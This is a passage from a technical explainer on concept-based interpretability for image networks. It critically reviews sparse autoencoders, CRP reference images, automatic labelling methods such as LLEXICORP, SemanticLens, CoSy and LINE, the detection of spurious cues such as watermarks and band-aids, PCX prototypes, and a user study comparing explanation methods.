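| 64 times | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores rose even when the autoencoder had no more components than the original layer, so forcing most activations to zero helps by itself.

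In a test of the score against human judgement, 71 online workers compared two sets of highly activating images at a time and chose the set more focused on a single thing. Three workers answered each of the 1,000 questions, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 to 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

This is good evidence that large differences in the score correspond to visible differences. It is weaker evidence that autoencoder components have clearer reference images than ordinary ones, because the table shows only the best component in each case. The autoencoder's set is 64 times as large, so it is more likely to include an extreme component, perhaps one that is active only on a few near-duplicates. A typical component may score much lower.

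The score also favours components that are usually inactive. Suppose an ordinary neuron is half active on 10,000 varied photographs and fully active on 20 similar pictures of parrots. Pairs of unrelated photographs vastly outnumber pairs of parrot pictures, so the neuron's score is close to the average similarity of unrelated images, perhaps 0.01. An autoencoder component that is active only on the same 20 parrot pictures might score 0.9, even though the top 20 images are the same for both. The neuron's low score fairly describes its behaviour over all images, since you can't infer much about a photograph from the neuron being half active. But the low score doesn't show that the neuron's reference images are confusing.

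The paper shows an ordinary neuron whose top images range from mobile phones to rulers, next to an autoencoder component whose top images all show parrots. A fairer comparison would pick components of both kinds at random and ask people to predict which new images activate them, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for ordinary neurons.

Measuring similarity with DINOv2 introduces the same bias as measuring it with CLIP in the tests of PURE. A component for the colour red might be active on berries, ambulances and hens, and would probably score lower than a component for one breed of dog, although both have a single meaning.

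Changing the components' activations gives stronger evidence that they are meaningful. The paper inserted an autoencoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images by passing CLIP's output to a language model. Setting one component to a chosen value at every patch could make the answers include or leave out the corresponding concept, with the language model unchanged. Reference images alone can't show such effects, because they show only what occurs together with an activation.

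Training was the most demanding step. Each autoencoder trained on a single high-end graphics card for 100,000 steps of 4,096 vectors, about 410 million in total. The analyst has to train a separate autoencoder for every layer of interest. Each may contain tens of thousands of components, although only about 20 are active for a given vector. The components don't cover the part of a vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so relevance that flows through that part stays unexplained.

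Cropping is also harder than for a convolutional channel. Most of the autoencoders in the paper use CLIP's class token, so there is no most active patch to crop around, and a method such as AttnLRP must mark the relevant pixels in the reference images.

A larger autoencoder may also split one multifaceted component into several narrow ones. Red, green and sliced apples could each get their own component. These components would each have more uniform reference images and a higher score than a general apple component. But an analyst who wanted to know how much the network relied on apples would have to recognise that the three belong together and add up their relevance.

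## From cropped images to a description

Once the reference images are cropped and masked, a person or a program has to describe what the visible regions share. A person can check the description against the component's conditional heat map on the photograph being explained, because the shared feature should appear where the map is bright. The description is a hypothesis about which other images will activate the component.

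The visible regions for the Northern Flicker's "black eyes" channel contained only black or brown eyes. Achtibat and colleagues add that cats and dogs also have black eyes, which makes the name easy to test. The name would be too broad if only birds' eyes activated the channel.

Ordinary heat maps for a model that estimates people's ages marked the eye region on three different faces. Achtibat and colleagues concluded from the reference images that the model placed one face in the group aged 3 to 7 because of its large irises and round eyes. They concluded that it placed another in the group aged 25 to 32 because more of the white of the eye was visible and the eyebrows stood out, and a third among the over-60s because of heavy wrinkles and a large, knobby nose. These descriptions are much more informative than the heat maps. But viewers already know that children have large irises, so they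 may see this feature in any set of crops from children's faces, even if the model does not rely on it.

A name can also be more specific than the evidence supports. For example, a woollen scarf on a railing has the threads and horizontal structure that contributed to the "animal on branch" channel. If a photograph of the scarf activated the channel strongly, "something fuzzy on a horizontal bar" would be a better description.

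Sometimes no name fits a channel, as with several of those relevant for the Gray Catbird. Leaving such a channel unnamed is more accurate than naming it from the heat map. If the heat map marks the catbird's wing, the name "wing" would be based on that one photograph and not on the other images.

### Captions from a language model

Naming the 4,224 channels in VGG-16's convolutional layers by hand would take 70 hours at one minute per channel. MILAN (2022) automates this work by captioning masked reference images with a network trained on human-written descriptions. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) criticises MILAN for often missing broad concepts and producing descriptions that are too narrow.

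Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, have a language model write the entire explanation. They run CRP on VGG-16 to find the five channels in a layer that are most relevant for a photograph. CRP also supplies a heat map for each channel and a set of reference images with their own heat maps. GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, then works through three kinds of prompt:

1. Naming. For each channel, the model names the visual pattern that the reference images share. The researchers ask for a pattern that a convolutional filter could recognise, because the model otherwise also considers properties that are not visible.
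2. Context. The model receives the original photograph, the predicted class and the channel's name, heat map and relevance. It decides how the name relates to the highlighted region and how that region relates to the class.
3. Summary. The model combines the five texts in non-technical language, without seeing the images again.

For a photograph of a lizard that VGG-16 labelled "American chameleon", the summary listed lizards, elongated shapes, green leaves or stems, scaly texture and circular openings. The reference images for circular openings showed cassette reels and birdhouses, and the channel's heat map marked the lizard's eye. The connection between the eye and these openings is plausible, but a viewer would be unlikely to guess it from the lizard alone.

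The summary also attributed 40.62% of the influence to the "lizards" channel. The percentages for the five channels add up to exactly 100, so they appear to be shares of these five channels' combined relevance, not of the whole layer's. In the earlier experiment on VGG-16's last convolutional layer, it took 58 channels to cover 85% of the positive relevance. The "lizards" channel therefore probably had much less influence than the summary suggests.

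A photograph of a cheeseburger produced a more serious problem. GPT-4o named the third most relevant channel "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", based on reference images of items such as matchsticks. The channel's heat map marked the French fries in the photograph. GPT-4o explained that fries have a similar shape and often accompany cheeseburgers, which strengthened the prediction. A simpler explanation is that the channel responds to parallel rods and that "wooden" was wrong. But the second prompt treats the name as given, so GPT-4o justified the mismatch instead of correcting the name.

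The instructions encourage this by allowing the answer that the named concept is absent but often occurs together with whatever the heat map marks. In one of the researchers' examples, the channel is named "sand" and the image shows a camel on grass. The model is supposed to answer that the network recognised sand, because camels are often on sand. That conclusion rests on the language model's knowledge of camels, and CRP provides no evidence for it. A wrong channel name would cause the same mismatch between name and image. If the model finds no connection, it is instructed to conclude that the concept isn't relevant to the prediction, even though CRP selected the channel for its high relevance.

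To evaluate the texts, Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers about the explanations for eight randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with each statement.

| Statement | All five channels | Most relevant channel | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the pattern in the reference images | 78 | 94 | 70–77 |
| It identifies the highlighted areas in the photograph | 61 | 85 | 52–58 |
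| The explanation of the concept's presence is reasonable | 67 | 92 | 58–63 |
| The explanation is useful for understanding the prediction | 65 | 92 | 56–58 |

The first channel did well, but a summary depends on all five channels. If each name's chance of being right equaled its agreement rate for the first statement, and the errors were independent, all five names would be right in about 27% of summaries. In three quarters of the answers, respondents called the summary helpful, and in a third they called it more helpful than the separate descriptions.

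The volunteers judged whether a text seemed to fit the images beside it. They didn't have to use the text to predict anything, and the study didn't compare the texts with deliberately wrong ones, so a plausible error like the wooden fries could have received good ratings. The researchers used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models may name patterns better, but they still couldn't revise a name in this pipeline.

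### Components as vectors

Captions are hard to compare automatically. "Round openings" and "circular holes" mean the same thing but share no words. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* avoids this problem by turning each component into a vector.

SemanticLens usually starts from the 30 images that activate a component most. It uses CRP to crop away everything whose attribution is below 1% of the highest value, a much looser limit than the 40% used for masks. A CLIP model then converts each crop x into a vector F(x), and the average of these vectors represents component k:

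ϑₖ = (1/n) Σ F(x)

where n is the number of crops. CLIP also converts text into vectors and places a caption near the images it fits. The component can therefore be compared with any text t:

a(k, t) = s(ϑₖ, F(t)) − s(ϑₖ, F(∅))

Here s is cosine similarity and F(∅) is the vector of the text template with no concept filled in, such as "a photo of a". Subtracting the second term removes similarity that comes only from the template. To search a network, the analyst fixes t and ranks the components by score. To label a component, the analyst fixes k and chooses the highest-scoring text from a list, or leaves the component unlabeled if that score is below a threshold.

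In the last block of a ResNet-50, this procedure labelled 146 of the 2,048 neurons "dog", 34 "insect", 32 "food" and 31 "bird". A search for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford found no matching neuron. A search for "Hamburg" found neurons with maritime and harbour-like reference images. A neuron for ships and cranes would rank highly for "Hamburg" because CLIP associates the city with its harbour, so the match doesn't mean that the network represents the city itself.

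The vectors can also be used to compare networks. For each component of one network, SemanticLens finds the most similar component of the other, then averages these similarities. Individual components can also be compared to see how the networks differ. For example, one ResNet-50 used a neuron for mop-like textures to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. A version with more training had a neuron specific to the dog.

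Three further measures describe how easy the components are to interpret:

- Clarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a component's crops.
- Polysemanticity is 1 − s(u₁, u₂). A clustering method divides the crops into two groups, and u₁ and u₂ are the sums of the vectors in each group.
- Redundancy is (1/m) Σₖ max s(ϑₖ, ϑⱼ) for a set of m components, where the maximum is over all components j other than k.

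The following simplified example applies clarity and polysemanticity to components with four crops each.

| Crops | Similarity between crops | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four nearly identical dogs | 1 for every pair | 1 | 0 |
| Two dogs and two mazes | 1 for the same subject, 0 for different ones | 0.33 | 1 |
| Four loosely related scenes, divided into two pairs | 0.33 for every pair | 0.33 | 0.5 |

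Low clarity can mean either two clear themes or one vague theme, and polysemanticity helps tell them apart. The example also shows how averaging can lead to a poor description. If the directions for dogs and mazes are at right angles, the component's vector lies halfway between them and has a similarity of 0.71 to each. A text in that same halfway direction, perhaps "texture", would have a similarity of 1 and be chosen, even though it describes both groups poorly.

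The paper tested the measures in studies with more than 218 paid online workers. The measures for clarity, similarity and polysemanticity correlated with the workers' judgements at above 0.74. When the task was to pick the odd component out of three, the measures often did better than the workers, who may have been hurrying. These results support the measures as estimates of how the crops look to people, but they don't establish that a component responds to what its crops have in common. Components with similar crops can also have different uses, as the button and key channels do.

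### Scoring a description

The most direct test of a description is whether it predicts the component's activation on new images. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the difficulty with six photographs of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron for pets is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Share of activating images that fit the description (recall) | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron (precision) | Images that do both, divided by images that do either (IoU) |
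|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Asking people whether a name fits the top crops measures only recall, so the broader name "animal" scores as well as "pet". This applies to someone checking their own label and to the volunteers who rated LLEXICORP's names.

*CoSy* (2024) tests descriptions by using them as prompts for an image generator. It compares the component's activations on the generated images with those on a control set of natural images of random concepts. One score, AUC, is the chance that a generated image activates the component more than a control image does, so 0.5 means no difference. Another, MAD, is based on the difference between the two sets' average activations. The test needs no labelled photographs, so it works for any description a generator can illustrate.

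CoSy doesn't detect when a description is too narrow, which is the reverse of the weakness in reading crops. Images generated from "dog" all activate the pet neuron, so "dog" scores as high as "pet", even though cats activate the neuron too.

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scoring measures for both faults. They took correct labels and either removed half at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or added an equal number of wrong ones, to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often the scores dropped across vision and language models.

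| Measure | Description too narrow | Description too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| AUC in the form CoSy uses | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, random sample of inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Correlation here compares the component's activation on each input with how well the description fits that input. Correlation passed both tests, as did IoU and three other measures. The last row shows that it also needs a representative sample, because using only the top inputs makes it behave more like recall. Most failures came from rare concepts. If only one image in a thousand shows pets, wrongly counting another one in a thousand hardly changes a measure that depends mostly on the other images.

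Correlation also did best on neurons whose function was already known, such as the class outputs of a network. Its average score for separating correct from incorrect descriptions was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.70 for MAD. Oikarinen and colleagues regard their two checks as a minimum requirement, so passing them doesn't guarantee that a measure is good.

### Comparing the automatic methods

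The SemanticLens paper scored its labels with a variant of CoSy. The researchers used an image generator to make 40 pictures for every label in a list, then recorded each neuron's average activation on each label's pictures. The chosen label's score ranges from 0 (the worst label in the list) to 1 (the best). The paper compared its method with CLIP-Dissect and with INVERT, which matches activations with labelled photographs.

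| | ResNet-50, object parts and attributes | ResNet-50, ImageNet classes | VGG-16, object parts and attributes | VGG-16, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| INVERT | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| SemanticLens | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

SemanticLens had the highest score for parts and attributes on four of the five networks tested. The paper suggests that cropping may be the reason, since methods that use whole images can overlook small parts. The benchmark didn't include SemanticLens without crops, so it doesn't isolate their effect. A score of 1 means only that no other label in the list did better, even if the whole list is unsuitable. In the first block of the ResNet, SemanticLens scored 0.53 and random labels from one dataset scored 0.51, so its labels there were only slightly better than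 random ones.

A comparison from April 2026 raises doubts about the use of crops. LINE, developed by Zaigrajew and colleagues, searches for a description instead of captioning reference images. A small language model proposes a description, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the network's average activation on them is the score. The language model then uses the scores of earlier descriptions to propose another, usually for ten rounds. For one neuron, the search began with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting", which activated it more. About a quarter of the final labels were new ones from the language model, and the rest came from the initial list of ImageNet classes.

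The researchers compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and the method of Bai and colleagues, which captions crops as well as whole images. A software bug affected Bai's method on transformers, so the fairest comparison is on the four ResNets. The following figures are averages of the reported results, and each result is based on 100 neurons.

| Method | AUC on generated images | Correlation on real images |
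|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.058 |

LINE has a clear advantage in AUC, but AUC is close to what the method optimises. It searches for descriptions whose generated images activate the neuron, and the main CoSy test used the same image generator. When LINE used a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

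Zaigrajew and colleagues blame crops for the low AUC of Bai and colleagues' method. They argue that crops often produce misleading images, which the captioning model can describe only in broad terms such as "various perched creatures", and they doubt that cropping is a viable way to analyse neurons. The correlations don't support such a strong conclusion. On the ResNets, the crop-based method does as well as LINE on the only measure in the table that passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' checks. A broad description scores lower when a generator turns it into a mixture of images, but it may still match the component's full range better than a narrow one.

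All the correlations are very low. A correlation of 0.058 accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in activation. The measure uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how well a description fits each image, so some of the weakness may come from errors in SigLIP's estimates. The ranking still shows which short labels are better, but it gives no reason to think that any of them would let a person predict a neuron's activation on an ordinary photograph.

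### How errors reach the final wording

An automatic description can sound confident even when it is based on poor crops. For example, bright spots in images of a bird and a drilling machine misled Achtibat and colleagues. If faulty crops showed only those spots and left out the thin lines that the channel responded to, a captioning model might describe them as "small, brightly coloured spots". SemanticLens could even give these crops a high clarity score, because they would look alike. The description would not reveal the mistake, but images generated from it would probably activate the channel only weakly.

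The describing model adds its own errors, even when the crops are right. With everything else unchanged, SemanticLens scored an average of 0.49, 0.52 or 0.54 depending on which of three CLIP models it used. With the best of these models, adding a few words around each label raised the score from 0.50 to 0.54. Neither change affects the network under study, so the labels partly reflect how CLIP arranges images and words.

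Scoring doesn't catch every mistake, because the image generator also has limits. LINE's generator failed to depict the abstract description "weighted axis", and a correct description that it can't draw would receive a low score. This problem matters most in specialised fields such as medical or satellite imaging, where Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that good generators may not exist.

Another test removes only the named object from a real photograph. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this with an image-editing model. Removing a volcano and a steam train reduced the activations of the neurons named after them to almost zero. This is stronger evidence than a high activation on generated volcanoes, because the rest of the scene stays nearly the same. But the editing model sometimes left the object in place or introduced artefacts, so if the activation stays high, someone has to check the edited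 picture to see whether the name was wrong or the object was still there.

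## Finding unwanted cues, and how well people read the explanations

A description of a component is especially useful when the component responds to something the network shouldn't be using. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the object, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one product. Researchers also call it a Clever Hans feature, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. Testing on images from the same source doesn't reveal the problem, because those images contain the cue too.

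### A watermark on a photograph of a safe

Achtibat and colleagues started with one photograph that a VGG-16 classified as "safe". The heat map marked a horizontal band across the middle, where the photograph had a watermark. To find the channels responsible, they added up each channel's conditional heat map within that band. In the tenth of the network's thirteen convolutional layers, channels 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486 contributed most.

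In the images that activated these channels most, the channels appeared to respond to white strokes, and there was no sign of watermarks. In the images with the highest relevance, the white strokes were parts of written characters. Someone who saw only the first set could reasonably describe what activates the channels but would have no reason to suspect a spurious cue.

The researchers then set the 20 channels with the most relevance in the band to zero, one after another. The network became less confident, but the watermark channels were not decisive for recognising the safe. Achtibat and colleagues concluded that the network also uses legitimate features and works correctly on safes without watermarks.

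This conclusion goes further than the experiment, which used a single photograph. The layer has 512 channels, so others may still have carried information about the watermark. Some of the 20 may also have responded to other white lines in the picture, so part of the loss may be unrelated to the watermark. A more direct test would be to edit the watermark out of many photographs of safes and add it to photographs of other objects.

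Next, they reversed the search, starting from channel 361 and looking for the classes for which it was most relevant. Photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, and the conditional heat maps highlighted the characters. The writing was thin, white and hard to see, which may be why nobody had removed it from the dataset. For "puma" and "spiderweb", the same channel responded to whiskers and web threads, which are legitimate features of those classes.

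The search started from one suspicious photograph and found several affected classes without labelled watermarks. It also showed that deleting the channel could harm the recognition of pumas and spiderwebs, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the network separately for each affected class. But they did not repeat the switching-off test for the other classes. Relevance in this layer has passed through three convolutional layers with the z-plus rule, which weakens the influence of the starting class. High relevance for "mop" may therefore partly reflect the channel's activity on photographs of mops, and it doesn't show how much the network needs the watermark to recognise a mop.

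The search also needed a suspicious heat map to start from. The watermark on the safe stood out because the heat map marked a band of text. If a watermark lies across the object itself, the heat map can look sensible, and nobody would have a reason to examine the channels behind it.

### Bare skin and shirt collars

A second photograph, of a man standing in water, shows a stronger dependence on unwanted cues. VGG-16 classified it as "swimming trunks", but the five most relevant channels in the last convolutional layer responded to the man's upper body, skin and hair, and to the water. None seemed to respond to the trunks. When the researchers set the channels for bare skin to zero, the network's confidence dropped quickly.

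The drop in confidence alone doesn't prove much, because removing the most relevant channels should lower it whatever they respond to. The reference images show that these channels respond to skin. Whether relying on skin is a fault depends on what the classifier is for. Skin is a fairly reliable sign of swimming trunks in holiday photographs, but not in a shop's catalogue where the trunks lie flat on a table.

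Some unwanted cues count against a class. Achtibat and colleagues trained another VGG-16 to classify faces as female or male. It correctly classified one photograph as "female", but the heat map showed negative relevance at the person's bright yellow collar. Two channels with high absolute relevance had reference images of shirt collars, which suggests that the network treated the type of clothing, rather than its colour, as evidence against "female". An analyst who inspected only the channels with the highest positive relevance would have missed this.

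### Band-aids in images of skin lesions

Achtibat and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on ISIC 2019, a dataset of skin lesion photographs with diagnoses such as melanoma and melanocytic nevus, a benign mole. The network reached 82% accuracy on images held out from training. Many of the photographs contain colourful band-aids, which have no diagnostic meaning. For one such photograph, the most relevant channel in the last convolutional layer was 248, which responded to colourful band-aids. The most relevant channel in the first layer was 12, which responded to yellow.

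To measure the effect of band-aids, the researchers inserted one into the network's activations instead of into the photograph. They ran the network on an image with a band-aid and copied the activations at the positions the band-aid covered. They then blended these into the activations for an image without one:

Z(α) = Z + α · M · (Z′ − Z)

Here Z is an activation for the image without a band-aid, Z′ is the activation at the same place for the image with one, and M is 1 where the band-aid was and 0 elsewhere. If Z is 2 and Z′ is 6, α = 0.5 gives an activation of 4 where the band-aid was and leaves it at 2 elsewhere.

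Across 160 randomly chosen images, inserting the band-aid raised the score for the benign mole the most and lowered the score for melanoma the most. This sometimes changed the diagnosis. A network with this fault could miss a melanoma because of a band-aid beside it.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers took 25 images with band-aids and replaced the activations at the band-aid with average activations from an image of plain skin. This lowered the score for the benign mole. In the first experiment, the inserted patch may have covered part of the lesion, which could have lowered the melanoma score even if the network ignored band-aids. Replacing a band-aid with skin doesn't hide a lesion, so the two results together make a good case that the network uses band-aids as evidence.

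The two experiments are weaker evidence about channel 248, because both changed all the channels in the affected region. The relevance of channels 248 and 506 rose when the researchers inserted a band-aid and fell when they removed one. This fits the interpretation, but changing only channel 248 would have tested it directly.

### Background in detection and segmentation

Spurious cues often come from the background, which is easier to study in models that locate objects because their training data include each object's location. A detection model draws a box around each object, and a segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) extended CRP to both under the name L-CRP. The backward pass starts from the class score of one box in detection,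 and from all the pixels that the model assigned to the chosen class in segmentation.

Ordinary heat maps are not very informative for these models because they often look much like the predicted object outline. Splitting the map by channel can reveal unexpected cues. In one example, a channel for vertical bars contributed to the detection of a horse, and its conditional map marked the hurdle the horse was jumping over.

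The study also compared ranking channels by relevance with ranking them by activation, which the original channel-removal experiment did not do. The researchers set channels to zero in the order of each ranking and measured how far the output fell over 100 predictions. A higher score in the table means the ranking put influential channels nearer the top. Scores are comparable only within a column.

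| Ranking | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 4.54 | 3.25 | 2.43 | 1.42 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 4.24 | 2.52 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.41 | 3.79 | 1.81 | 1.11 |
| Gradient | 4.45 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| Activation | 2.83 | 2.10 | 1.49 | 0.82 |

Ranking channels by activation did worst on all four models. These models process scenes with several objects, so many strongly active channels respond to objects other than the one being explained. The gap may be smaller for a classifier that processes one object at a time. LRP's advantage over plain gradients is less consistent. On DeepLabV3+, both gradient-based rankings beat every version of LRP, and they beat the z-plus version by a wide margin.

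Dreyer and colleagues use a context score to find channels that respond to the background. The score is the share of a channel's positive relevance that lies outside the object's box or outline, averaged over several images. For example, if a channel for spotted skin has a relevance of 8 inside a giraffe's box and 2 outside it, the context score is 0.2. If a second, equally spotted giraffe stood nearby, the same share computed from an activation map would be at least 0.5, because the channel would be active on both animals.

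The score depends on the class as well as the channel. One channel for wavy texture responded both to birds' feathers, which are part of the object, and to the water around boats, which is background.

To check the scores, the researchers replaced or blended the background with noise or plain colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. The relevance of a channel with a high context score should change a lot. L-CRP's scores correlated at 0.69 with the measured changes, compared with 0.65 for scores from activation maps and 0.25 for Grad-CAM. The activation scores ranked the channels almost as well as L-CRP's but greatly overestimated their use of the background. They differed from the measured values by 36 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model, while L-CRP's differed by 16 to 20.

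This check favours L-CRP somewhat, because it measures the effect of a new background by the change in relevance, not in the model's output. If LRP assigned too much relevance to a background channel, both numbers could be wrong in the same direction.

The researchers also tested the output directly in a few cases. YOLOv6 used channels for dogs when it detected frisbees. After the researchers edited the dog out of one photograph, the model no longer detected the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in photographs with a dog and had no significant effect in photographs without one. This clearly shows a background effect, but 6% is small, and the missed frisbee is a single example. The edit may also have changed the picture in ways unrelated to the dog.

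In the training data, 97% of images with a surfboard also contain a person, while only 5% of images with a person contain a surfboard. Switching off the person channels affected surfboard detections more than switching off the surfboard channels affected person detections. The model relied more on context where the context was more predictive in training. In some photographs, switching off three background channels made the model miss the surfboard.

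### Comparing a prediction with typical ones

Inspecting channels one photograph at a time takes a lot of work, and a viewer often can't tell whether a channel's contribution is unusual. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a method that compares each prediction with typical predictions for the same class.

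For every training image of a class, PCX computes the relevance of each channel in a layer and stores the values as a vector. It then models these vectors as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, and the analyst chooses how many. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, which represents one typical way of recognising the class. The centre rarely matches a real image's vector, so PCX displays the closest training image. For a new prediction, PCX subtracts the prototype from the new relevance vector and calculates how likely the relevance vector is under the mixture.

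The following invented numbers are for a photograph of a flamingo.

| | Feathers | Red colour | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average relevance in the prototype | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Typical spread around the average | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Relevance in the new photograph | 42 | 10 | 30 |
| Difference | +2 | −20 | +20 |
| Difference divided by the spread | +0.2 | −2 | +4 |

The network used red much less than usual and water much more. Both differences are 20, but the water difference is more surprising because the relevance of water normally varies less. An ordinary CRP explanation would list feathers and water as the leading channels, and a viewer could not tell from it that red was unusually weak.

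Dreyer and colleagues found several problems in ImageNet by looking at prototypes. Some showed mislabelled images, with tigers in the class "tiger cat", buses in "passenger car" (a railway carriage) and butterflies in "lacewing". Others showed possible shortcuts, such as cats in boxes or buckets, dogs with tennis balls, and white wolves or lynxes behind fences. Some classes had so many low-resolution photographs that the network used channels for blur to recognise milk cans and ties.

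The researchers chose relevance over activation partly because relevance vectors separated eight classes of cats more clearly on a two-dimensional map. Some of this separation is built in, because the backward pass for each image starts from a class score, which gives the relevance vectors information about the class that activation vectors lack. A fairer comparison would start every backward pass from the same output.

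PCX's outlier warning can also miss the most widespread shortcuts. If most training photographs of safes had a watermark, relying on the watermark would be typical, so PCX would treat a safe with one as ordinary and be more likely to flag a safe without one. To find a shortcut that affects a whole class, someone has to inspect the prototypes and recognise that a feature doesn't belong there.

#### Floods and cars seen from drones

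Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, applied CRP and PCX to two models that analyze drone images of a flood in Germany's Ahr valley. PIDNet was trained on 1,321 images to mark flooded areas, and a version of YOLOv6 was trained on 435 images to detect cars. The car detector was unreliable, with an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 would mean no missed cars and no false detections.

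PIDNet needed a new LRP rule because some of its layers multiply a signal by a gate value between 0 and 1. The rule assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. This conserves relevance, but the explanation leaves out why the gate was open or closed.

In a test that removed channels in order of importance, rankings by LRP's epsilon rule, gradients and Grad-CAM all did well. Ranking by activation did only slightly better than a random order. This agrees with the earlier results for detection and segmentation, which also showed no clear advantage for LRP over gradients.

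PCX divided the car detections into four groups: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group contained 11% of the training examples, and its relevance vector pointed in almost the opposite direction to the average for all cars (cosine similarity of −0.98). Heydari and colleagues suggest warning the user whenever a new detection falls into this group. A rescue team would then know that the model had poor examples of that type of image.

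In one validation image, the model mistook a window in a roof for a white car. PCX flagged the detection as an outlier because a channel named "white vehicle side windows" had much more relevance than in the closest prototype. The explanation is plausible, but the channel's name is probably too specific. The prototypes came from the model's stem, the block that processes the image first, where a filter covers only three by three pixels. Such a filter can respond to a bright edge or a colour but can't recognise a vehicle window. Its reference images show car windows because later layers use the filter there.

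One caught mistake also isn't enough to judge how useful the warnings would be in practice. That depends on what share of the model's false detections PCX flags, and what share of its correct ones. Both rates would be easy to measure with a detector that makes as many mistakes as this one.

#### Searches that start from the network

*BlueGlass* (2025) looked for unwanted features in Grounding DINO, a detection model, by training a sparse autoencoder on its activations. A person then inspected the 64 candidate objects that most activated each of the autoencoder's components. One component responded to hands, which the paper classifies as a spurious correlation. The examples were chosen by activation, so they show that the component exists but not how much any detection depends on it.

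*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to remove the human inspection. Its method builds a graph of the concepts in a vision transformer and how strongly they are connected. For a given class, it finds the component that represents the class, then looks for spurious concepts connected to that component. The paper's examples are the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a transformer trained on ImageNet.

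The paper defines a spurious correlation as a feature that the model relies on but that rarely occurs with the class in an unbiased environment. Finding such correlations is hard to automate fully. For example, dogs and frisbees often appear together in real life, so the dog might not count as spurious by this definition, even though relying on it made the detector miss a frisbee. Whether a cue is acceptable also depends partly on where people will use the model.

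### Recognising a known cue

In all of these cases, researchers read their own explanations. To find out whether other people can use them, Achtibat and colleagues ran a study with 125 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. The workers didn't necessarily know anything about AI.

The researchers prepared two versions of VGG-16. For the first, they added a black border, about nine pixels wide, to the training images of 30 randomly chosen classes, so the border became a clue to the class. For the second, they added it to all the training images, so it was useless as a clue. On the images in the study, cropping out the border lowered the first model's class score by 31% on average and the second model's by 0.3%. Each question in the study therefore had a correct answer that didn't depend on any explanation method.

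Each of the five methods had 25 workers, and each worker saw explanations from only one method. Each worker saw explanations for 14 images with a border, seven from each model. For each image, they decided whether the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
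| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people who saw Integrated Gradients learned almost nothing, yet they were the most confident. The two heat maps with the finest detail, from LRP and Integrated Gradients, were rated clearest. CRP was rated least clear, although its difference from Grad-CAM is too small to matter. Achtibat and colleagues think the amount of information may have overwhelmed some workers. Clarity ratings are evidently a poor measure of whether an explanation helps people.

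CRP users recognised 89% of the cases in which the border mattered and 73% of those in which it didn't, raising false alarms in the other 27%. This would be a serious limitation in an audit where most predictions are sound. If the border affected 10 of 100 predictions, users would raise about 9 correct alarms and 24 false ones, so about a quarter of the alarms would be right.

#### What produced the advantage

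CRP's lead over Grad-CAM is about 17 percentage points, or 3.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the choice of sample size weakens this evidence. According to the paper, the researchers chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy between CRP and the other methods would become significant. This is normal practice if they calculated the number in advance from a pilot study, but the reported p-values would be too low if they kept adding people until the results were significant. Repeating the study with a sample size fixed in advance would remove this doubt.

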